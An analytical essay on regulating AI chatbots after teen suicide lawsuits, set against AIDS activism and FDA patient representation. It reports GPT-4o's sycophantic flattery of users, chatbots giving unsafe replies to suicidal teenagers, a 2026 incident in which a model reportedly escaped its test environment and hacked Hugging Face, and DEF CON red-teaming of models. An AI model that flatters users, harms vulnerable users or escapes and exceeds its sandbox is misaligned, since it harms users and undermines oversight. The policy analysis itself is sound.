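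Testing a chatbot one message at a time can hide how dangerous it is over many messages. Suppose that it responds safely to 99 percent of messages about suicide. It will get an excellent score on such a test, but a person who sends 300 of these messages has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), if each failure is independent of the others. The real problem was probably worse. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation went on. The families, who had no training in testing AI, had the long conversations that the tests had neglected.

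Chat logs show what a chatbot said, but they are weaker evidence that it caused a death. Suppose that 1,500 American teenagers die by suicide in a year and that 70 percent of them had used a chatbot. Then 1,050 families would find chatbot conversations on a phone even if chatbots had no effect. Similar coincidences misled many of the parents who blamed the whooping cough vaccine. Those parents had little more than timing to go on, whereas a chat log can reveal a fault in the product. If a chatbot tells a suicidal child to keep quiet, the company has something to fix whether or not the reply changed the outcome, though a family suing over the death still has to prove that it did.

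### What the companies changed

The companies began to change their products long before any court had decided who was to blame.

| Date | Change | The company's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Character.AI added a pop-up directing users who mention self-harm to a suicide prevention line | It had been investing in safety for six months |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT | For teenagers, safety should come before privacy and freedom |
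| November 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Regulators and news reports had raised questions about its effect on teenagers |
| December 2025 | OpenAI gave its models separate rules for conversations with under-18s | Teenagers have different developmental needs |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens | Protections should be automatic, and users should not be able to turn them off |

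Character.AI announced the first of these changes on the day Garcia sued, and OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued. Some of the work must already have been under way, but the timing suggests that the suits at least sped it up. The December 2025 rules forbid romance, encouragement of emotional dependence and claims to be human, according to *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), a statement by OpenAI's head of global policy.

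Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the suits by Garcia, Juliana's parents and other families. The settlement spared the families a trial, but the terms were confidential and no jury heard the evidence, so other parents still don't know what the companies' internal documents would have shown. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Meta has also barred minors from its chatbots, and that Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI.

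### The first laws

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 243, the bill Garcia had supported. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks and keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for them. Broadly, a companion chatbot is one that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that chatbots that only handle customer service don't count.

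At the same time, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It would have stopped companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit conversations with them. Newsom said it might amount to a total ban for minors. He may have been right, since no company can guarantee that a language model will never say such things. The bill's defenders could answer that a chatbot that might encourage a child to self-harm shouldn't be offered to children.

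Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states (*The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). A bill in Washington state followed lawsuits by families elsewhere (Axios, *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations*, 2026). By 1 September, twelve states had passed chatbot laws, which Tobey, Carr and Atleson compare in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

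All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Ten add protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content. The laws have no shared requirement to test chatbots before release. Connecticut comes closest to requiring it. The state adopted a version of the rule that Newsom had vetoed, which depends on what a chatbot might foreseeably do to a child, and a company can hardly know that without testing. In August Colorado's attorney general proposed rules under which the state would consider a company's testing when judging whether its safeguards were reasonable.

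### Adam's Law

The Raines campaigned for a stronger California chatbot law in August 2026, and the legislature passed it on 31 August, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. In *A Victory for Children*, a statement released by Senator Steve Padilla's office, the Raines called it "a serious and much needed step forward". Newsom signed it on 10 September with 12 other bills on children's safety online. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) lists them. One bans AI chatbot toys for children for four years, a simpler and much stricter rule than any in the chatbot law.

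Most of Adam's Law, whose text CalMatters (2026) publishes, takes effect in July 2027. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use a company's companion chatbots for at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and gets no push notifications. Companies must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbots from encouraging self-harm, simulating romance, flattering excessively or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support. When there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide, the company must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. If it knows that a child has died or been seriously hurt because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years, so that other families can get the kind of evidence the Raines found on a phone.

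The law also creates the clearest duty to assess a chatbot before release. Before offering a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, a company must write a risk assessment that summarises its evaluations of possible harms to children and explains how it ran them. It must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found. A company that used only public tests must justify not running its own. But the law requires the results of "any evaluation", sets no score that a chatbot must reach and doesn't make the company wait for official approval. This is closer to a car maker's certificate than to premarket approval, except that the government has written no standard for the company to certify against.

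A large company must have its first outside audit by 2029, or before it first offers a companion chatbot if that is later, and then one every two years. It also needs an audit before releasing a change that, by its own assessment, will increase the risk to children. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, though a small company's app can attract many lonely teenagers.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a negligent change to the default settings affected 20,000 children, the penalty could reach $100 million. Families can sue when a child is harmed because a company broke the rules on crisis response, default settings or harmful replies. They can't sue over a skipped risk assessment, so only prosecutors can enforce the law's testing rules.

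### Who shaped the bills

OpenAI supported Adam's Law in public while trying to influence it in private. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to speak to the governor in the last week of negotiations, although a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken. That Friday, lawmakers narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. It isn't clear whether Altman influenced the change.

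| | Earlier drafts | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General duty | Ensure that the chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of harm to a minor | None |
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before each new or substantially changed chatbot |
| Audit | Every year, with a full report to the attorney general | Every two years, with a summary; the attorney general can get the full report for cause |
| Information for the public | A yearly report by the attorney general | A summary that the company writes |
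| Suits by families | Could include punitive damages | Actual damages, legal fees and court orders; no mention of punitive damages |

Most of these changes favoured the companies, but moving the risk assessment to before release made the law stronger. Companies also won a compromise on memory, the feature that lets a chatbot draw on earlier conversations. The law requires it to be off by default for younger children but allows it for 16- and 17-year-olds if the company has controls to keep it from reinforcing dangerous topics. OpenAI, which praised this compromise in its letter to Newsom, argues that memory helps the system detect worrying patterns. That is plausible, but memory can also help deepen a user's attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI could test which effect is larger.

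In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill co-sponsored by the children's group Common Sense Media, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. The two then proposed rival ballot measures, which they merged in January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) said the joint measure would require companies to estimate users' ages, give parents control and prevent chatbots from simulating romance with children. Like drug company money in patient groups, such an alliance raises the worry that the company will capture the group. In this case, though, the legislature later passed a law that lets families sue.

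In other states the dispute was over who would have to comply. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed. Legislators often copy one another, but these bills also shared provisions that Oregon's law lacked. Five of the six excluded chatbots built into another service, which could exempt Google and Meta. The bills also limited victims' ability to sue, in some cases leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone, and narrowly defined when a company has to treat a user as a minor.

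Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. Google did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had helped write the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Nobody has shown who drafted the shared wording, though Google's support makes coordination likely.

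By September, all of the six states except Arizona had a companion chatbot law. The industry did not get everything it wanted, as the laws in Colorado and Georgia require companies to make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, which is stricter than the wording that worried campaigners in March.

Campaigners' main alternative is to treat chatbots like any other product that can hurt people. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, which more than 70 organisations have endorsed, compares them to a charger that starts a fire. Garcia made the same legal argument. This approach keeps companies responsible for harms that legislators didn't foresee, which a list of banned replies would not cover. Companies object that they can't predict what a jury will call a defect. In California, start-ups and trade associations complained about the cost of complying with the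 Assembly version of Adam's Law, while the Children's Advocacy Institute thought the bill was too weak.

### The states sue

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI separately, using the same outside lawyers and large passages of identical text (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would spend more time with it, and misled the public about its safety. OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents families, filed another three private suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

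Under consumer protection law, a state can generally win by showing that a company deceived people about its product. The state doesn't have to show that the chatbot caused any one death, which is the hardest thing for a family to prove. The states want penalties and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless the developer can show that it is aligned with human values. A judge may well find this request too far removed from what OpenAI told parents about a chatbot.

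### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

The bereaved parents thought GPT-4o was too agreeable, but many other users loved it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users complained of losing a tool they had built their work around, and others of losing a friend. Within about a day Altman promised to bring it back for paying users, and it returned within the week.

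AIDS activists spent more than a year persuading officials to endorse parallel track. GPT-4o users got the old model back in days, without having to show that it was good for them, because OpenAI's subscribers could cancel, the company still had the model, and it needed nobody's permission to restore it.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with almost anything. The company later explained that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In trials before release, users had liked the new version, while some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was off. OpenAI released it on the strength of the users' response. Their approval served as a surrogate endpoint for benefit, and it was a poor one, because people can like a reply that does them no good.

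Later research supports that suspicion. Myra Cheng, a Stanford researcher, and colleagues ran experiments with 1,604 people in 2025. Those who got flattering replies about a personal conflict became more sure that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person, but they rated the replies as better and were keener to use the chatbot again. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end. The researchers did not assign how much people used it, so lonely people may have used it more.

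OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that clinicians had compared the models' replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that an updated GPT-5 gave 52 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. The company was testing its own products, but this is the most relevant evidence on whether GPT-4o was more dangerous.

Users also had reason to defend companion apps. Bethanie Maples of Stanford and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3 percent, about 30 people, said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and relied on students' judgments of their own past, so it can't show that companion apps prevent suicide. But ignoring their accounts would be as careless as ignoring Adam's chat logs.

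The evidence that GPT-4o should not have been the default model for hundreds of millions of people was fairly strong, but that doesn't settle whether adults who knew its faults should have been able to keep it. There is little evidence that it harmed the particular adults who asked for it back, so their campaign can't fairly be called a backfire. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. With more than 800 million weekly users, that could have been several hundred thousand people.

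OpenAI had six months to find out which side was right. It could have asked for volunteers among GPT-4o users, moved a random half of them to the newer model early, and compared the two groups' loneliness, sleep and contact with friends. Instead, as with the free ddI programme, many people received the restored model without a comparison group.

### What the new rules may cost

There is no good evidence yet on whether the laws protect children, mostly because nine of the first twelve and Adam's Law don't take full effect until 2027. Under SB 243, companies will start reporting in July 2027 how often they referred users to crisis services. Those counts won't show whether the law protects children, because a rise could mean that more children are in distress or that companies have become better at noticing them.

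Researchers could learn more from changes that have already happened, such as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors. Because the ban began on a known date, they could compare the app's heavy teenage users with similar teenagers on other apps, before and after it. They would need to know where the teenagers who left Character.AI went next, because moving to a chatbot with weaker safeguards would not make them safer.

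The harms to privacy are easier to foresee. A company has to know which users are children before it can protect them, and Bagchi argues that it can't verify this without invading their privacy. Adam's Law reduces the problem by relying on an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system or app store, so the chatbot company doesn't need to ask for identity documents. A company can avoid determining ages by giving everyone the protections for children, but then adults would lose features they want. The record-keeping rule also puts privacy at risk, because the conversations a family may need as evidence are among the most private things a teenager has written.

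Parental notice could deter some teenagers from asking a chatbot for help, such as those whose parents are the problem. The law lets a company skip the notice if it would put the child at risk of serious harm, but the company has to judge that risk from a conversation. Children must also be told in advance that a linked parent may be notified, which is fair to them but may make some of them keep quiet.

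The time limits also affect ordinary use. O'Leary writes that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skills or getting things done. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, as OpenAI's support for the law implies, a 17-year-old revising for exams will hit the two-hour limit unless a parent has linked an account and raised it. The limit is a reasonable guess at how to prevent very long conversations, which the Raines' evidence suggests are the dangerous ones. But the law sets the same limit for doing homework as for confiding in a chatbot, and nobody has tested whether two hours is right for either.

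## Seats for affected people in testing and approval

The Raines helped write a law, and GPT-4o's users got their model back for six months, but neither group gained a lasting role in how OpenAI tests its next model. AIDS activists gained a lasting role in drug research. Once scientists began to take them seriously, the activists asked for seats on the committees that designed the trials.

### The AIDS trials committees

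The government ran its AIDS trials through a network of hospitals called the AIDS Clinical Trials Group. Committees of researchers decided which drugs the network would test and how. In May 1990 ACT UP protested at the National Institutes of Health, partly to demand a place on these committees. The network set up a Community Constituency Group of people with HIV and their advocates, and its members joined the committees with the right to vote. Hospitals in the network also formed community advisory boards, which discussed local trials with researchers and explained them to patients.

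A member who reads a draft trial plan can ask whether patients will really travel to the hospital three times a week, or whether they will be allowed to keep taking their pneumonia medicine. At that stage the researchers can fix a bad rule by rewriting a paragraph. Once the trial has started, changing the entry rules can make early results hard to compare with later ones.

It is hard to say how much the seats themselves achieved. Statisticians were already pressing for looser entry rules in 1990, so the trials would probably have changed somewhat even without community members on the committees.

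### The FDA's patient representatives

The FDA gave patients a more formal role by appointing them to the advisory committees of outside experts that review drugs. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) dates the first appointments to 1991. Congress wrote patient participation into law in 2012.

The FDA recruits representatives when it needs somebody who knows a particular disease. Candidates must be adult US citizens who have had the disease or been the main carer for somebody who has. They need to know most of the available treatments and be able to speak for other patients as well as themselves, but they don't need scientific training. The agency teaches them its procedures, sends them the evidence two or three weeks before a meeting, and pays them for their time and travel. They become temporary government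 employees, so the FDA first checks whether they own shares in a company that the agency's decision could affect.

Representatives advise on how much risk patients would accept for a given benefit, which side effects count as serious, and what a trial should measure. An old FDA brochure suggests that a representative might ask whether the fatigue a drug causes would limit its usefulness. A statistician can report how many patients were tired, but someone who has lived with the disease can better judge whether they would keep taking the drug.

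According to the FDA, patient representatives can vote on drug committees but not on the panels that review medical devices. If the agency asked a panel about something like the Rotenberg Center's shock device, the patient representative could speak but not vote.

Many representatives have little to do. FDA's *Patient Participation in Medical Product Discussions* (2016) counted more than 200 of them. In 2015 they served on 42 advisory committees and took part in 17 consultations with the agency's reviewers. With roughly one representative at each, most can't have served at all that year. The rise in consultations, from four in 2012, is encouraging because they can take place while a company is still planning its trials. An advisory committee usually meets after the trials are over, as the Duchenne families found.

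### Whether the votes change anything

Nobody has shown that patient representatives' votes change which drugs the FDA approves. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) found that the agency mostly followed its committees between 2010 and 2021, but it did not separate patients' votes from experts' votes. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reported that the typical committee had 15 voting members. One patient among 15 decides the result only if the other 14 are evenly split. Even then the FDA can go against the vote, as it did after the committee on eteplirsen split seven to six.

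Joseph Golec, a finance professor who studied advisory committees, said in *Surprising Conflicts of Advisory Committee Speakers* (2016) that patient representatives recommended approval more often than other members, though the sample was small. They may be too lenient, or they may know better than the experts how bad the disease is. Telling which is true would require checking how the drugs they supported turned out.

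Patient representatives' questions may matter more than their votes. FDA staff have said that the representatives raise points nobody else would. Researchers could test whether the questions have an effect by reading meeting transcripts and checking whether a problem that a patient raised first later appeared on the drug's label or in a follow-up study.

Patients have complained for years that they can't see what effect their input has. When the FDA asked for views on patient participation in 2014, it received 185 comments, and several commenters asked it to explain how it weighs what patients tell it. In *NHC Response to Impacts of PFDD Meetings RFI* (2026), the National Health Council was still asking for a practical framework for using what patients say at the agency's meetings on particular diseases. The council has relied heavily on drug company money, but a group could make this complaint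 without wanting more drugs approved.

Some patient and consumer representatives also have ties to industry. Kanter and Mankowitz examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent of them, a patient representative or the consumer representative, who speaks for the general public, was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11 percent, the group had taken money from the company whose drug the committee was reviewing. Often nobody mentioned the connection at the meeting. The form that members fill in beforehand covers such ties in a section called "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 percent of the form's space. The study is evidence of a gap in the rules, but it did not test whether these ties affected votes, so it is not evidence that industry controlled the committees.

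A committee seat also gives people no say if the committee doesn't meet, and the FDA decides when to call its advisory meetings. McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that the agency held no advisory meeting on a drug between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. Meetings have since resumed, including the July one on the Duchenne therapy deramiocel.

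### A proposal for AI

Anna Lenhart wants the government to create a version of the FDA's programme for AI. *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program* (Lenhart, 2026), a memo that the Federation of American Scientists published in June, proposes recruiting "decision subjects", the people an AI system makes decisions about. They would include job applicants whom software screens and families applying for housing vouchers. The memo matches each thing FDA representatives advise on with something similar in AI.

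| Patient representatives advise on | Decision subjects would advise on |
| --- | --- |
| How much risk is acceptable for a benefit | Acceptable error rates |
| What counts as an adverse event | What counts as an AI incident, and how people can contest a decision |
| Which symptoms matter most | How to classify harms |
| Trial design, recruitment and consent | How to run tests, including research ethics |
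| Which outcomes a trial should measure | Which metrics or benchmarks matter |
| Product labels | What developers must disclose |

The row on error rates is the easiest to illustrate. Suppose that 10,000 families apply for vouchers and that a city can set its screening software in two ways. The strict setting wrongly rejects 300 eligible families and wrongly accepts 100 ineligible ones. The lenient setting wrongly rejects 100 and wrongly accepts 500. The strict setting makes 400 mistakes and the lenient one 600, so an engineer who counts mistakes will choose the strict one. But the lenient setting wrongly rejects 200 fewer families and wrongly accepts 400 more, so it is better if rejecting an eligible family is more than twice as bad as accepting an ineligible one. Testing the software can't determine how bad each mistake is, but a family that has spent a winter in a shelter knows something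 relevant to that judgment, and so does a city official who has to find the money.

Lenhart would start with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. Representatives would help it test AI systems before buying them and monitor them afterwards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would consult them on standards for particular uses, such as hiring or education. Congress could later add similar programmes to new laws. Representatives would get pay and training, including help with not feeling intimidated by experts. The government would evaluate whether they had affected any decisions, which would also have helped the FDA programme 30 years ago.

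The proposal does not extend to testing frontier models in general. Lenhart considers general standards for testing AI a poor fit for decision subjects, because their knowledge concerns a particular setting. That seems right for testing whether a model can help somebody make a chemical weapon, since people don't learn chemistry by living in a city that might be attacked. The argument is less convincing for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use for advice, because the parents who read their children's chat logs knew something about long conversations that OpenAI's tests had missed.

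Another practical difference from medicine is that a job applicant may never learn that software rejected their application. Lenhart suggests recruiting through job centres, libraries and community groups. That would find people who have dealt with such systems, but not necessarily those who fared worst.

### What AI companies have tried

AI developers have already asked members of the public for help, mostly through surveys and one-off events.

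| Exercise | Who took part | What they could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | The principles used to train an experimental model |
| Public red-teaming at the DEF CON hacker conference, 2023 | 2,244 visitors | Nothing directly; they reported faults in eight developers' models |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | The company's written rules for its models, if it agreed |
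| A project with Microsoft Research, 2026 | Three disability organisations | The terms for using their own photographs |

None of these exercises is known to have stopped, delayed or altered a release decision.

Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to have a sample of Americans propose principles for such a list and vote on one another's. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The company then trained two small models, one on each list. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias and did as well at language and mathematics. Anthropic did not offer this experimental model to customers, but in 2024 it added one of the public's principles, on being understanding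 and accessible to people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3, its main line of models at the time. One sentence in a long list may not have affected many replies.

OpenAI's survey asked people to rank possible replies to sensitive questions, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed with it. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some of the wording and rejected other suggestions, such as allowing political material tailored to particular groups. It published its reasons, and most FDA representatives get no such explanation. But OpenAI also chose the questions, and it did not ask whether to release a model.

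At DEF CON, visitors each had 50 minutes to red-team a language model, which means trying to make it misbehave, for example by stating false facts or revealing a hidden credit card number. They succeeded in 2,702 of 17,469 conversations, or about 15 percent. The developers learned of many faults, but nothing obliged them to fix any before their next release. Hackers are also good at tricking a model, which is different from noticing how it fails people who trust it.

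Anthropic and OpenAI surveyed broad groups of people, which is a sensible way to learn what the public wants but is poorly suited to finding rare harms. Suppose that one person in 100 has had an eating disorder, and that a chatbot gives a harmful reply to 5 percent of these people in a test session. A representative sample of 1,000 people will include about ten of them, with about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one gets a harmful reply. If the company instead recruits 100 people who have had an eating disorder, the chance rises to over 99 percent with a tenth as many testers. These testers would need clinical support during the test, which is one reason to pay them properly.

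The Microsoft project did recruit the people concerned. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) describes work with three groups representing people with dwarfism or impaired vision, whom AI image generators often portray badly. Each group had signed a contract that included payment and had collected 400 photographs of its members for training and testing AI. The groups then wrote their own licences, choosing which uses to permit or forbid. They worried that they could not check whether anyone followed the licences, and a developer can still release a model without their photographs. But they could refuse to share the photographs at all, whereas the survey participants had nothing the companies needed that they could withhold.

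### Token seats and useful ones

Much of the criticism of these exercises goes back to Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 described a ladder of citizen participation with eight rungs. At the bottom, officials manipulate people into supporting a plan. In the middle, they inform people, consult them, or give them a few seats on a board that others control. At the top, citizens share or hold the power to decide. Arnstein wrote that participation without that power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" (quoted in Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022, *Power to the People?*) and that it lets officials say they considered every side.

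Most participation in AI is still on the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) places ordinary practice at informing or consulting "at best". For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers that called their approach participatory and found that most of the projects consulted people on details without letting them make the main decisions. The researchers they interviewed often wanted to do more but lacked time and money. The FDA's representatives, with about one vote in 15, also belong on the middle rungs.

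Pandey and Saxena think better consultation won't solve this. They use the term "legibility trap" for agencies' habit of omitting demands not to deploy a system from the record. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for instance, officials counted six meetings about software that scores families for the risk of child abuse. The records list caseworkers, advocacy groups and a judge as consulted, but not the families the software scores. Some critics object that such software treats poverty as a sign of danger, and the official documents contain no reply.

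In Oakland, California, the city council can't approve new surveillance technology until it has considered the advice of a privacy commission and found that the benefits to residents outweigh the costs. The city must justify buying a camera system, for example, and then report on its use every year. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police had not given it the documents it had asked for.

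According to Pandey and Saxena, their argument would fail if somebody found a public AI system that a well-run consultation had made accountable without any outside legal authority. The AIDS committees dealt with drugs, so they are not an exact counterexample, but the activists on them had real influence without any legal right to their seats. Their power came from the trials' need for patients. This fits the more general point that participants need some power that the institution doesn't control, but it suggests that the power needn't come from a law.

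Affected people will find it harder to get that kind of power over the largest models. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) argue that no community process can overcome the cost of training them, which can exceed a billion dollars. They concentrate instead on systems that people adapt from these models for schools, farms or factories. A developer that has already collected its data also needs the consent of very few people.

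The argument for partial influence is that it can improve a test without changing who makes the decision. Members of the public found faults at DEF CON that the developers could use, and the Americans Anthropic surveyed produced a list that led to a less biased model. Elmqvist and colleagues describe a project in which contributors without formal training helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages. If participants had refused to take part until a company handed over control, these gains would have been lost.

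A better test protects people only if somebody acts on the result. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts, and affected people in their place would have been just as easy to overrule. A developer could make this harder if, before releasing a model, it published what its outside testers asked for, including any request not to release it, and explained its answer. The company would still decide, but regulators, journalists and the testers could check whether a warning had changed anything.

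## Campaigns over frontier AI risks that fall on everyone

AIDS activists could influence drug trials because researchers needed patients, but the people who might die in a catastrophe caused by a frontier AI model have no similar leverage over its developer. Nobody can identify these people in advance, since an epidemic engineered with a model's help, or an AI system that escaped human control, could kill people who had never used a chatbot. No such catastrophe has happened, so campaigners have no evidence of harm like chat logs or water samples, and they are asking governments to act on a forecast.

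### Why large groups organise badly

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. If a campaign succeeds, everyone benefits, including those who did not take part. One person's help can decide the outcome in a small group but makes almost no difference in a large one, so a self-interested person in a large group leaves the work to others.

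If joining a march lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in a billion, and an American values their own life at $10 million, marching is worth one cent to that person, much less than the bus fare. But it is worth the same to each of some 340 million Americans, or about $3.4 million in total. Olson's argument applies here because one person's effort makes so little difference to the risk. People often summarise it as a claim about small stakes, but it holds even when each person could lose their life.

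There are few AI developers, and a rule that delayed a release could cost each of them a great deal, so they have good reason to lobby. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Leading the Future, a network of political funds, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

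AIDS patients were also a fairly small group with a lot to lose. Many lived in the same few cities, and they knew they were dying. At ACT UP meetings they could get news of trials and treatments. Olson called such rewards selective incentives and thought large groups usually needed them. Somebody who joins a campaign against AI catastrophe gets company and perhaps some peace of mind, but no more protection than people who don't join.

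Olson's theory is better at explaining why so few of the people affected take part than why some do, because people also march and vote out of duty or anger.

### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

| Benefits go to | Costs fall on | Wilson's term | Example |
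| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Banning the shock device |
| A few | Many | Client politics | Approving an expensive drug on weak evidence |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Safety standards for cars |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | State pensions |

A rule requiring developers to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it would belong in the third row. Wilson thought such laws were hard to pass but possible when somebody took up the cause of people who weren't organised, often after a scandal or disaster. American drug law fits this pattern, since Congress acted in 1938 after Elixir Sulfanilamide and in 1962 after thalidomide. Waiting for a disaster before acting is much worse if the disaster could kill millions.

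The closest thing to a scandal so far came in 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, says that people were shocked, then heard that the model's guardrails had been deliberately switched off for the test, and then attention moved to other news. The essay borrows the writer Roman Krznaric's argument that rapid change needs a crisis, ideas ready to put in place and a movement to keep up the pressure, and concludes that there are plenty of ideas for AI but the movement is missing.

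### From two protesters to a thousand

PauseAI, the best-known protest group, wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced systems until there are proven safety measures and democratic controls. Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that two people took part in the group's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days.

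The warning became less precise as it spread. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and judged current models low-risk. Foot's article mentions a 10 percent chance "by the end of the decade", which is four years away.

| Date | Protest | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
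| 2023 | PauseAI UK, London | 2 |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About 24 |
| 20 October 2026 | Walkout, outside OpenAI in San Francisco | About 24 |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI, London | About 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds |

The September count comes from Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026). KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that the October rally was one of many in 50 American cities and on college campuses, so the San Francisco figure is a poor guide to the national total. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* and Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) both put attendance at the November march, which PauseAI called its largest, at about 1,000. Even if only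 20,000 people had signed up in September, no more than one in twenty marched two months later. This is consistent with Olson's account of collective action, since marching takes much more time than signing up.

The November march was about as big as ACT UP's protest at the FDA in 1988, but the AIDS activists got much further. They wanted changes that the FDA could make, and they met its officials within two weeks. PauseAI marched on Downing Street to demand a halt that Britain could not impose by itself on American and Chinese companies.

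Some activists have pressured the developers directly. In 2025 a handful of people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's office, told Transformer that one-day protests don't put pressure on a company, and that protesters have to come every day and be "actually annoying". The strikes got press coverage, but the developers continued their work.

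In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by a person described as a senior member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI already barred its members from illegal activity. Even so, reporters soon asked about the dangers of building a protest movement at all.

### Which tactics help

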